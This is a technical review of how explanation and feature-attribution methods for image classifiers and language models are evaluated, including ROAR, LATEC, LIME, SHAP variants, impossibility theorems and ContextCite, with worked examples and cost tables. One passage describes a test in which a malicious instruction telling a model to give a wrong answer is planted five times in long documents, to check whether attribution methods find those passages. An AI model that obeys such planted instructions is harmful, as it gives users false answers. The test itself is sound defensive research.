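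where cov is the covariance between the maps, var is the variance of each map's scores, and c is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 and c = 0.0009, the pattern factor is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. The maps count as almost completely different, which is a near-perfect result on this test. Gradient maps of deep networks are themselves rather noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

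Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when layers are randomised. For example, if a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, its upper layers cannot either, so the lake should score near zero before and after the upper layers are randomised. Randomising one layer may also barely change the output of a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. Their argument no longer applies once every layer is random, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection still does.

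The weight randomisation test is still useful for catching methods that behave like edge detectors, but it is a poor way to rank the others. In Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, which covers regions of the picture with a blurred copy, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods that had beaten them on the randomisation test.

### Removing pixels and retraining

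A deletion test on images has the same weakness as one on text, since a photograph full of grey holes looks unnatural to the classifier. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), introduced by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deals with this by letting a new classifier get used to the holes. The tester

1. makes a saliency map for every training and test image;
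2. replaces the top-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour;
3. trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images;
4. measures its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy is better, because it means the method found pixels that the new network could not do without.

Deleting pixels removes information, but it also makes images look unlike those a classifier was trained on. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was right 76.68% of the time on intact ImageNet images. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held the information needed for most of the correct answers, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

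After retraining, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random deletion and often did worse. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over 15 noisy copies of the image, did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance instead of their average, helped a lot.

Hooker and colleagues partly acknowledge a serious limitation of these results. The retrained network differs from the one whose decisions the maps explain. If the original classifier recognised juncos by their beaks, the retrained one can learn to recognise them by their tails. Accuracy then stays high after the beaks are deleted, and a faithful map gets a bad score. ROAR measures how much useful information a method removes from the images, which can differ from how well the method describes a particular model.

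### A test that fails to scale

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of deletion, on three image collections. They also ran the reverse test, in which the top-scored pixels are kept and the rest deleted. That made

$$18 \times 5 \times 2 \times 3 = 540$$

altered datasets. They trained five networks on each to average out chance differences, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Even without the reverse test, it would have taken 1,350. Adding one new method to the removal test takes 25 runs per image collection.

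Making the maps also takes a lot of computation. In this test, Integrated Gradients uses 25 gradient calculations per map, and SmoothGrad repeats that for 15 noisy copies of each image, for a total of 375 per image. Applying this one method to ImageNet's roughly 1.33 million training and test images takes about half a billion gradient calculations, before any retraining begins.

Other researchers responded by testing on smaller images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have needed too much retraining. Even on CIFAR-10, comparing eight methods at five levels with three repeats took 120 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 for this reason. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels on each side, so they have about one forty-ninth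 as many pixels as a standard 224-pixel ImageNet input. The test that best controls for unnatural images is therefore hardest to run on large images, where evidence is most needed.

### Blurry maps win

ROAR also favours maps with a particular shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted pixels at random from bird photographs, either scattered or in a single rectangle. Neither method uses the classifier, but they affect the retrained network's accuracy very differently.

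| Pixels deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can fill in scattered holes from the surrounding pixels, but a large rectangular hole can hide an entire object, such as a bird. When a test removes the top-scored pixels, a method whose top-scored pixels form a solid patch will therefore do better than one that scatters them, even if both are equally faithful.

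Blurring a map makes its top-scored pixels clump together. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from nine methods and baselines on three image collections, at three levels of deletion. The blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of the 81 comparisons. They also got better scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to stop the shape of the deleted area from revealing the label. The effect was consistent, but some of the improvements were small.

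Blurring can't add information about the classifier. If Z stands for the classifier and the explanation method, X for the image, A for the original map and Ã for the blurred one, then

$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The inequality holds for any processing that uses only the map. Song and colleagues illustrate it with a two-pixel image whose label equals the first pixel, while the second pixel is noise. Someone could process every map so that the first pixel always ranks highest. The processed map would then be the same for every classifier and reveal nothing about any of them, yet deleting its top pixel would destroy all information about the label and earn a perfect ROAR score.

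This makes Hooker and colleagues' ranking harder to interpret. They noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. Some of the best methods' advantage could come from the shape of the removed regions alone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* offers independent support, since smoothing its maps brought their ROAR results level with those of the two best methods. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' roughness alongside the scores. A random rectangle would also be a fairer baseline than random pixels for any method that produces smooth maps.

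### Images with a known answer

The surest way to know which part of an image a classifier uses is to design the task so that only one part is useful. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99% test accuracy. If a picture shows a 7 beside a rectangle, a correct explanation map highlights the 7 for the first network and the rectangle for the second. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object. An edge detector would produce the same map for both networks, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Pictures with no added shape are less useful because it isn't clear what the second network's map should highlight.

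They built a similar test by placing two photographs side by side. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so the other photograph was irrelevant. After training, the maps for an espresso paired with a baboon highlighted only the espresso. This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of example pictures rather than a count of successes, the photographs were only 64 pixels wide, and the classifier was right only about 77% of the time. The network could also still use the baboon photograph, although doing so wouldn't help it predict the label.

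*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) closes that gap by arranging several images in a grid and controlling which cells each output of the network is connected to. If the output for "espresso" has no connection to the other cells, any score in those cells is an error. The grid also gives a clear chance level, because a map that spreads its scores evenly puts 25% of them in the right cell of a two-by-two grid and about 11% in the right cell of a three-by-three grid. Enlarging the grid is like adding filler to a text, because the evidence stays the same while the irrelevant area grows.

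*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses synthetic birds with removable parts. A tester can redraw the same bird without its beak, measure how much the classifier's output changes, and check whether the explanation gave the beak a matching score. Redrawing the bird avoids the grey hole that ordinary deletion would leave. If the training images also include birds with missing parts, the new picture is similar to what the classifier was trained on. However, a simple drawn bird has far fewer possible clues than a photograph.

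Testers can also plant a shortcut during training, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class, like the one on the horse photographs described earlier. They then check that the classifier relies on it, for example by adding the watermark to a picture of another class and seeing whether the label changes. Without this check, a map that ignores the watermark might be correct, because the classifier might ignore it too. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used planted shortcuts to test whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. A method can highlight the shortcut correctly and still fail to reveal it to a user who has thousands of maps and, unlike the tester, doesn't know to look for a watermark.

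### Twenty metrics and no agreed winner

Guided Backprop has now failed one test, passed a modified version of it, done better than the gradient on occlusion and done worse than random pixels on ROAR. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) examines how common such contradictions are. It introduces LATEC, a benchmark that runs 17 explanation methods through 20 metrics. LATEC covers photographs and other flat images, 3D medical scans, and point clouds (objects described as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. In total, it includes 7,560 combinations, about 327,000 maps and 378,000 scores.

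Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. On flat images, at least six methods each ranked first on at least one of these metrics. A method that combines attention with relevance scores ranked first of 17 on three of them, all of which remove highly scored parts of the image. It ranked sixteenth or last on three others. A researcher who used only two or three metrics, as is common, could have presented it as either the best method or one of the worst.

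Klein and colleagues then measured how often the metrics agreed more than chance would predict, by comparing the spread of each method's ranks across metrics with the spread of random ranks. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and a simple occlusion method, the metrics agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass their significance threshold in about 10% of cases. For three SHAP methods, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases, but for one of them, Kernel SHAP, they mostly agreed that it was unfaithful on flat images. The dataset and network had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

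Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over several reference images instead of using one blank image, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. It came last for simplicity on two-dimensional images, but Klein and colleagues doubt the simplicity metrics, which treat every pixel separately and give better scores to methods that highlight fewer pixels. Researchers introduced those metrics on very small images. On larger ones, the metrics rate a compact patch as more complicated than scattered dots, even though most people would find the patch easier to read.

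LATEC also provides weak evidence about scale. LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 6th of 14 on point clouds, 9th of 17 on 3D scans and 16th of 17 on flat images. Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and Kernel SHAP for high-dimensional inputs. This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the three kinds of data differ in much more than size and LIME's results on images also depend on how the tester divides each picture into regions.

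LIME seems to do much better in human ratings than on faithfulness metrics. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods, and the raters tended to prefer methods such as LIME and SHAP. Only 24 people took part, averaging more than 26,000 ratings each. Because this much human work is hard to repeat, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings. Such a model can score any number of new maps, but it mostly predicts how plausible a map looks, so it would favour a plausible map over a faithful one where the two differ.

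### From photographs to pathology slides

Image classifiers often divide a picture into patches, and the number of patches grows with the square of the picture's width. A pathology slide, which is a microscope-resolution scan of a thin piece of tissue, can be 100,000 pixels on each side.

| Image | Source units | Passes to mask each unit once | Units removed per step in a 20-step deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
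| 224-pixel photograph, 16-pixel patches | 14 × 14 = 196 | 197 | about 10 |
| 1,024-pixel image, 16-pixel patches | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 4,097 | about 205 |
| 100,000-pixel slide, 256-pixel tiles | about 150,000 | about 150,000 | about 7,500 |

With 16-pixel patches, the slide would have 39 million source units. The larger tiles make the number manageable, but each tile gets only one score even though it covers more pixels than the entire 224-pixel photograph. Leaving out blank glass also reduces the count, by an amount that depends on the tissue.

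Slide classifiers usually learn through multiple instance learning, in which each whole slide has one label, such as the type of cancer, and individual tiles have none. The classifier weights the tiles when it combines them, and researchers often display these weights as a heat map. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) shows such maps for a few slides of breast cancer and other tumours from a public collection. Pathologists confirmed that the highlighted areas were consistent with tumour, which the paper presents as qualitative evidence, not a pixel-level check.

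That caution is justified, because the pathologists' review tests whether the maps are plausible. A classifier might give tumour tiles high weights and still base its answer partly on something else, such as how the laboratory stained the tissue. The maps are also rescaled so that the lowest weight on each slide becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Every slide therefore has a brightest spot, even if its weights are nearly equal, and brightness can't be compared between slides.

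*ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) takes a more measurable approach by training the classifier to select its own evidence. During training, the classifier must give the correct label a high probability using only the tiles it keeps, and it is penalised for keeping too many. When distinguishing two types of lung cancer, it needed about 8.2 tiles on average to reach a probability of 0.90. A pathologist can look at eight tiles in a few minutes, but not at a heat map with 150,000 scores. The classifier was as accurate as the standard version or slightly better.

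The 8.2 tiles are enough for the classifier, but they may not be necessary. A large tumour can fill thousands of similar tiles, so if the selected eight were deleted, another eight might work as well. The number also comes from a classifier built to work this way, so it can't show whether a heat map from an ordinary slide classifier is faithful.

A 20-step deletion curve is already coarse on long texts. On this slide, its first step removes about 7,500 tiles, so it can't show whether a method ranks the eight decisive tiles first. Removing 1 tile, then 2, then 4, then 8 and so on would show this, and 18 such steps would be enough to cover the slide.

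Planted evidence would be a stronger check. A tester could copy eight tumour tiles into a tumour-free slide, confirm that the classifier's prediction changes, and count how many of the eight are among the 100 highest-scored tiles. If the classifier doesn't use tile positions, copying the tiles creates no detectable seam, but the tester should still match the staining of the two slides. A random ranking would put less than 0.1% of the planted tiles in the top 100 on average, so even a modest success rate would be well above chance.

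## Methods that mask the input, and how their cost and error grow

Masking methods need only a model's outputs, so they work on text and images, and on any model that outputs the probability of an answer. They differ in which parts of the input they hide, how often they rerun the model and how they use the results. These choices can change the running time from minutes to weeks on a long contract, though they hardly affect it on a ten-word review.

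### What each method does

Suppose a model reads a 20-sentence lease and answers the question "When does the lease end?" with "30 June". Each sentence is one source unit, and the output to explain is the probability of "30 June".

Masking one unit at a time and recording how far the output falls is usually called leave-one-out. For the 20-sentence lease, it takes 21 forward passes, including one on the full text. The opposite approach shows the model one sentence at a time and hides the other 19. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) call this "single text contribution" in *TracLLM*. It needs about as many passes, but on much shorter texts.

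Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values. It shuffles the 20 sentences, starts from an empty lease and reveals them one at a time in the shuffled order, each in its original place in the lease. A sentence's score for that shuffle is the rise in probability when it appears. Its final score is its average over e shuffles. Computing the scores takes about e × n passes for n source units.

LIME fits a linear surrogate model to the outputs for many damaged copies of the text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard version:

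1. Count the distinct words in the text, d. Pick a random number from 1 to d and delete that many randomly chosen words, wherever they occur.
2. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies, and run the model on each one.
3. Give every copy a weight, which is larger for copies that keep more of the text.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

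With the default settings, a copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine-tenths gets 0.02. Because the first step deletes every occurrence of a word, each word gets a single score for the whole document. If "June" appears on pages 2 and 40, its score in this version of LIME doesn't show which occurrence mattered. Using sentences as source units avoids this problem.

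KernelSHAP also fits a linear model, but with weights that turn the coefficients into Shapley values. A copy that shows s of the n units gets the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

and the fit must keep the adding-up property of Shapley values. With all 2ⁿ possible masks, the fit gives the exact Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP draws a random sample of masks, with probabilities proportional to w. For the 20-sentence lease, about 30% of the draws hide exactly one sentence or all but one.

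Fitting has an advantage over permutation sampling because every masked copy helps estimate all n scores. In permutation sampling, revealing a sentence helps estimate only that sentence's score.

### Counting the passes

The table gives the number of forward passes for one explanation. KernelSHAP has no fixed number of masks, so the table assumes ten per source unit.

| Method | 20 units | 200 units | 100,000 units |
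|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 201 | 100,001 |
| Permutation sampling, 10 shuffles | 200 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 10 masks per unit | 200 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | a number with 30,103 digits |

The total computation grows faster than these counts, because each pass also takes longer on a longer text. If the units are single tokens, leave-one-out on a 20-token text processes 20 copies of 19 tokens, or 380 tokens. On 200 tokens it processes 39,800, and on 100,000 tokens about 10 billion. The model's attention step adds to this growth because it compares pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

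Wang and colleagues timed several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, after dividing long documents into 100-word passages. Leave-one-out took 192 seconds on sets of Wikipedia paragraphs averaging 11,214 words, and 464 seconds on stories averaging 18,409 words. The stories were about 1.6 times as long and took 2.4 times as long to explain, so the time grew nearly with the square of the length. Permutation sampling with five shuffles took 456 and 1,043 seconds. It took a little over twice as long as leave-one-out, rather than five times as long, because a partly revealed document is on average half the length of the full one.

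The choice of source unit matters even more. Masking single words instead of 100-word passages in one of those stories would require 100 times as many passes, so leave-one-out would take about 13 hours to explain one answer.

### Sampling error

Each shuffle gives one noisy reading of a sentence's effect. If the readings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of e readings has a standard error of

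$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{e}}$$

If a sentence raises the probability of "30 June" by 0.80 in half of all shuffles and by 0.02 in the other half, its Shapley value is 0.41 and the standard deviation across shuffles, σ, is 0.39. The standard error is about 0.12 after 10 shuffles and about 0.012 after 1,000, so reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many passes.

This formula doesn't contain n, but a longer text still makes the ranking less reliable. If every irrelevant unit has a true score of zero and its estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise, the highest estimate among 20 such units is typically about 1.9 standard errors above zero. Among 100,000, it is about 4.4. Keeping the highest estimate equally close to zero therefore takes more than five times as many shuffles, and each shuffle also needs more passes.

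A linear fit to n units also needs at least about n different masked copies, because it has n unknown scores. With fewer, infinitely many sets of scores match the outputs equally well. For example, if sentences 3 and 17 are always hidden together, the outputs can't be used to determine how to divide the credit between them. LIME adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which forces a single answer, but the penalty then determines the division. LIME's default of 5,000 copies is plenty for a review with 35 distinct words but far too few for 100,000 units, unless most of the true scores are known to be zero.

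LIME's copies also become less informative about small changes as the text grows. In a document with 1,000 distinct words, only about five of the 5,000 copies are missing exactly one word. About half the copies are missing more than half of the vocabulary, so the scores largely describe how the model behaves on badly damaged text.

### How many samples are enough

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. The number of copies their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so going from 20 to 200 distinct words multiplies it by a billion. At the default weighting, the formula also contains a factor of about 10⁶⁹, so it can't be used to estimate how many copies are needed in practice. In their experiments, 5,000 copies were enough to match the theory closely on texts with about 30 distinct words.

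For simple models, LIME's scores converge to sensible values. If a model outputs 1 when "food" is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives "food" a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0. With a small decision tree, the words in the tree get large scores and the rest get scores near zero. With a linear model, each word's score is approximately proportional to its coefficient in the model times its value in the input. These results are a useful minimum standard, but language models are much more complicated.

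The weighting of the copies can also change a word's score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score when the weights fell steeply with each deletion and a positive score when they fell more gradually. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose how steeply the weights should fall. Using more copies would not resolve this, because each weighting has its own correct score.

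The theory for Shapley values gives a much more usable number. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, start from the full KernelSHAP fit, with one row of data for every mask. A row's leverage score measures how much the fit depends on that row because other rows can't replace it. Musco and Witter showed that a mask with s visible units has a leverage score of

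$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

There are exactly $\binom{n}{s}$ masks of size $s$, so every size has the same total. Leverage SHAP therefore picks a size at random and then a random mask of that size. With 200 units, only 1% of its masks hide exactly one unit or all but one, compared with about 17% for KernelSHAP. LIME's deletion step draws masks in almost the same way as Leverage SHAP. The two methods differ mainly in how they weight the copies and in the requirement that Shapley values add up.

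Leverage SHAP needs roughly

$$n\log n + \frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

masks, leaving out constants and for a fixed chance of failure. The squared error of the scores, relative to their true size, is then at most εγ. Here γ measures how poorly even the exact Shapley values predict the outputs when someone simply adds them up. The error therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, as in permutation sampling, and the bound is looser when the units interact strongly. Tyler Chen, Akshay Seshadri and colleagues (2025) later proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too, as Musco and Witter note.

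Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight tabular datasets, using tree-based models whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. With ten masks per feature, the median relative squared error on the hardest dataset was 8.8% for basic KernelSHAP, 1.6% for the optimised version in the SHAP software and 0.9% for Leverage SHAP. The corresponding unsquared errors are about 30%, 13% and 10%. Much of the improvement came from pairing each mask with its exact opposite, which cut the squared error by a factor of four or more.

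This is good progress, but it probably won't make 100,000-token explanations practical on its own, because n log n is more than a million passes at that length. The experiments also didn't include language models, whose input words may interact more strongly than the columns of a table.

### How unstable LIME is in practice

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanation of a text changes when only the number of masked copies changes. They compared explanations made with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies to the one made with the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two datasets, but 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. Longer documents generally had less stable explanations.

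Burger and colleagues do not identify the cause of the instability. Sampling error seems likely, because the explanations became more stable as the number of copies rose. On the film reviews, small changes in that number made a large difference below about 4,000 copies. Some earlier work had used only 500, which exaggerates how unstable LIME is at its default setting.

They then looked for small changes in wording that would alter the explanation. Their program, XAIFooler, replaces words with close synonyms while keeping the predicted label the same, and does not replace the words LIME ranks highest. In one example, a classifier predicts peptic ulcers from a patient's description of a rash and joint pain. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking without changing the prediction.

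The example shows that harmful edits exist, but it is weak evidence about ordinary rewording because XAIFooler deliberately searches for such edits. Some of the change in the explanation might even be faithful, because a classifier can keep its label while relying on different words. The example is compatible with LIME's good robustness scores in Mersha and colleagues' later comparison, since a method can be stable under most edits and still fail on carefully chosen ones. Neither those scores nor *LIME-LLM*'s tests on short texts establish how stable LIME is on documents of thousands of words.

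### Repeated facts

Even a perfectly stable method can miss evidence that the input states twice, as leave-one-out did in the earlier report example. Suppose sentence 3 of the lease gives the end date as 30 June, and sentence 17 repeats it. The model gives "30 June" a probability of 0.10 with both sentences hidden, 0.90 with either one visible and 0.92 with both. Leave-one-out therefore gives each sentence a score of only 0.02.

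Now suppose the date takes two steps to find. Sentence 3 says that the lease ends when the building permit expires, and sentence 17 says that the permit expires on 30 June. The probability is 0.92 with both sentences visible and 0.10 otherwise.

| Score for each sentence | Repeated fact | Two-step fact |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| One sentence shown alone | 0.80 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.41 | 0.41 |

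Leave-one-out fails on the repeated fact, and showing one sentence alone fails on the two-step fact. The Shapley value finds the right sentences in both cases because it averages each sentence's effect with and without the other one present, since sentence 3 comes before sentence 17 in half of all shuffles.

The longer a document is, the more likely it is to repeat the deciding fact. As a rough model, suppose each passage has an independent 1% chance of stating that fact. A 20-passage document that states it at least once then has a 9% chance of repeating it, and a 200-passage document that states it at least once has a 69% chance. Real documents probably repeat themselves more than this, since summaries and conclusions restate the main points.

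Wang and colleagues tested how these methods handle repetition by inserting the same malicious instruction, which told the model to give a particular wrong answer, five times into each long document. Across three collections, leave-one-out found only 13% to 18% of the passages containing the instruction. Permutation sampling with five shuffles found 55% to 63%. Showing the model one passage at a time found 77% to 83% and took about five seconds per document, but the test suits this method unusually well because each copy of the instruction works on its own.

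Repetition also makes Shapley values harder to estimate. If any one of five copies is enough, the first copy revealed in a shuffle gets all the credit for that shuffle. A given copy has about a 33% chance of never coming first in five shuffles, which would give it an estimated score of zero. That could explain much of what permutation sampling missed. Extra shuffles would fix this, but each copy's true score also shrinks as the number of copies grows. With 20 copies, each has a Shapley value of only about 0.04, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

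### What a single score per unit leaves out

The exact Shapley values for the repeated fact and the two-step fact are identical, yet deleting one sentence has almost no effect on the answer in the first lease and destroys it in the second. Better sampling can't reveal this difference, because the values are already exact and one number per sentence doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the two cases.

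*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies how this problem grows with the number of features. One example is a function that outputs 1 when all of its d features are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one or more features lowers the output by 1, so the scores of the deleted features should always add up to 1. That is impossible with two or more features. If each feature scores 1, deleting two should lower the output by 2, but it falls by only 1.

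You and colleagues added up the errors over all possible deletions and calculated the smallest total that any set of scores could achieve. For 2 to 20 features, the total closely followed

$$e^{0.665d - 1.171} - 1.030$$

They conjecture from this fitted curve that the exponential growth continues. Their proof only gives a way to compute a lower bound for each d.

The total error grows mostly because it adds up more deletions. With d features there are 2ᵈ possible sets to delete, and that number grows slightly faster than the total error. The average error per deletion therefore falls, from just under 0.25 with 10 features to about 0.18 with 20. The exponential curve does not show that a typical score becomes exponentially less accurate.

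But the average hides a serious problem. With 20 features, one of the best possible sets of scores gives each feature 0.1. Those scores are accurate for deletions of about half the features, which make up most of the possible deletions. If only one feature is deleted, the scores predict a fall of 0.1 when the real fall is 1. The error is therefore large for small changes, which people are likely to ask about.

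Scoring groups of features as well as single ones solves the problem in principle. You et al. proved that if a function is a sum of m terms, each depending on its own group of features, then m group scores can exactly predict the effect of every deletion and insertion. For the repeated fact, sentences 3 and 17 would each score 0.80 and the pair would score −0.78, because the second copy adds little. For the two-step fact, each sentence would score 0 and the pair 0.82, so the scores distinguish the two leases. However, someone has to find the right groups first, and a document with 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples.

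### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a different limit. They ask whether someone can use a feature's score to predict what happens when that feature changes slightly. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a somewhat higher income would help. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues call this completeness.
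- If the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. They call this linearity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values, and some baseline inputs lie outside the small range that the person is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a flexible family, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and the person knows nothing about it except the scores.

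Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting a score can guarantee better results than random guessing. If a rule recognises a harmful feature 80% of the time in the worst case, it may also give false alarms 80% of the time.

A model with only one feature shows why. Completeness fixes the feature's score as the output at the current input minus the average baseline output, and that difference doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling there. For example, an applicant's income can get the same score under two models even though a small raise would help the applicant under one and hurt under the other. The proof extends this argument to models with many features.

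The theorem concerns the worst case, so real models could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance, although those tests concerned single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own.

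The theorem does not directly cover a sentence that is either present or hidden, because such a feature can't change by a small amount. It can cover Integrated Gradients on text, where the features are the continuous numbers in each word's embedding. Someone could still make a similar mistake with masked sentences. In the lease that states the date twice, they could take sentence 17's Shapley value of 0.41 to mean that deleting the sentence would lower the probability a lot, when it would lower it by only 0.02.

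Bilodeau and colleagues also show that users can still reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes with the gradient, and can answer questions about larger changes by running the model repeatedly. Suppose the output never changes faster than a feature does, and someone wants to know whether changing that feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. Five random trials will detect such an effect about 92% of the time. Checking ten features jointly with a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, and this count grows exponentially with the number of features.

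Direct testing is therefore practical for narrow questions, even about long texts. Once the probability for the full lease is known, testing whether the answer depends on sentence 17 takes one more forward pass. Testing the deletion of sentences 3 and 17 together takes another, which would reveal the fall to 0.10 that leave-one-out missed in the lease with the repeated date.

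## Making masking affordable by grouping, searching and sparsity

Checking whether an answer depends on a given sentence takes one extra forward pass, but finding which sentence to check can take thousands. Researchers have reduced that number by scoring larger pieces of text, discarding parts of the document early, and assuming that only a few pieces or combinations matter. These shortcuts rely on assumptions about the document and the model, and they can fail badly when those assumptions are wrong.

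### Sentences instead of words

An average review in the IMDB film collection has 232 words and 10 sentences, so masking sentences instead of words cuts the number of possible masks from 2²³² to 1,024. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested whether this also makes scores more stable by running SHAP ten times on the same text and measuring how much the top quarter of the ranking overlapped between runs. Masking whole sentences instead of tokens typically raised the overlap by 62 to 67 percentage points on IMDB and by 25 to 65 points on medical abstracts.

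The improvement is hardly surprising for texts this short, because the sampling budget was 2,048 masks plus two per source unit, about twice the number of possible masks for ten sentences. The gain shrank to between 12 and 36 points on Wikipedia articles, which averaged 117 sentences. The classifiers were BERT and three closely related models, which normally accept at most 512 tokens, so they probably processed only the start of each article.

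The steadiness also depends on masking whole sentences. When Zafar and colleagues instead summed noisy token scores within each sentence, the overlap changed by between −17 and +13 points. Masking whole sentences seems to help because it leaves fewer scores to estimate.

Another test compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Sentence rankings from the two classifiers agreed more closely than token rankings on IMDB and the medical abstracts, but less closely on Wikipedia for all four model types. Disagreement doesn't always mean an explanation is wrong, since two classifiers can reach the same label from different words.

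Coarse units are also less precise. Zafar and colleagues removed text in order of its SHAP score until the classifier changed its prediction. On average, they had to remove 15% to 39% of the text with token scores, depending on the model and dataset, and 50% to 65% with sentence scores, partly because deleting a decisive word meant deleting its whole sentence.

People who saw highlighted sentences labelled texts slightly more accurately than people who saw highlighted words (84% against 80% on IMDB, and 65% against 61% on Wikipedia). Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and on IMDB people did best with no highlights (87%).

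### A sparse fit to a few dozen masks

A long document can still have hundreds of sentences, and an ordinary linear fit needs at least as many masked copies as it has unknown scores. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use far fewer copies by assuming that most of the scores are zero. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability, to make one damaged copy. Repeat this m times.
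2. Run the model on each copy and record p, the probability of the original answer.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but this scale has no limits, which makes it better suited to a linear model.
4. Fit the linear model with LASSO, which penalises the total size of the scores.

In symbols, LASSO chooses a starting value b and scores w to minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(g_i - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

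where g_i is the converted probability for copy i, and v_ij is 1 if sentence j is visible in that copy and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the small penalty in LIME's usual fit, this one sets many scores to exactly zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an answer about Antarctic weather, based on a 98-sentence text. They used only 32 copies, whereas an ordinary fit would need at least 99, one for each score and one for b. The sparse fit worked because two sentences mainly determined the answer, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. In general, the number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

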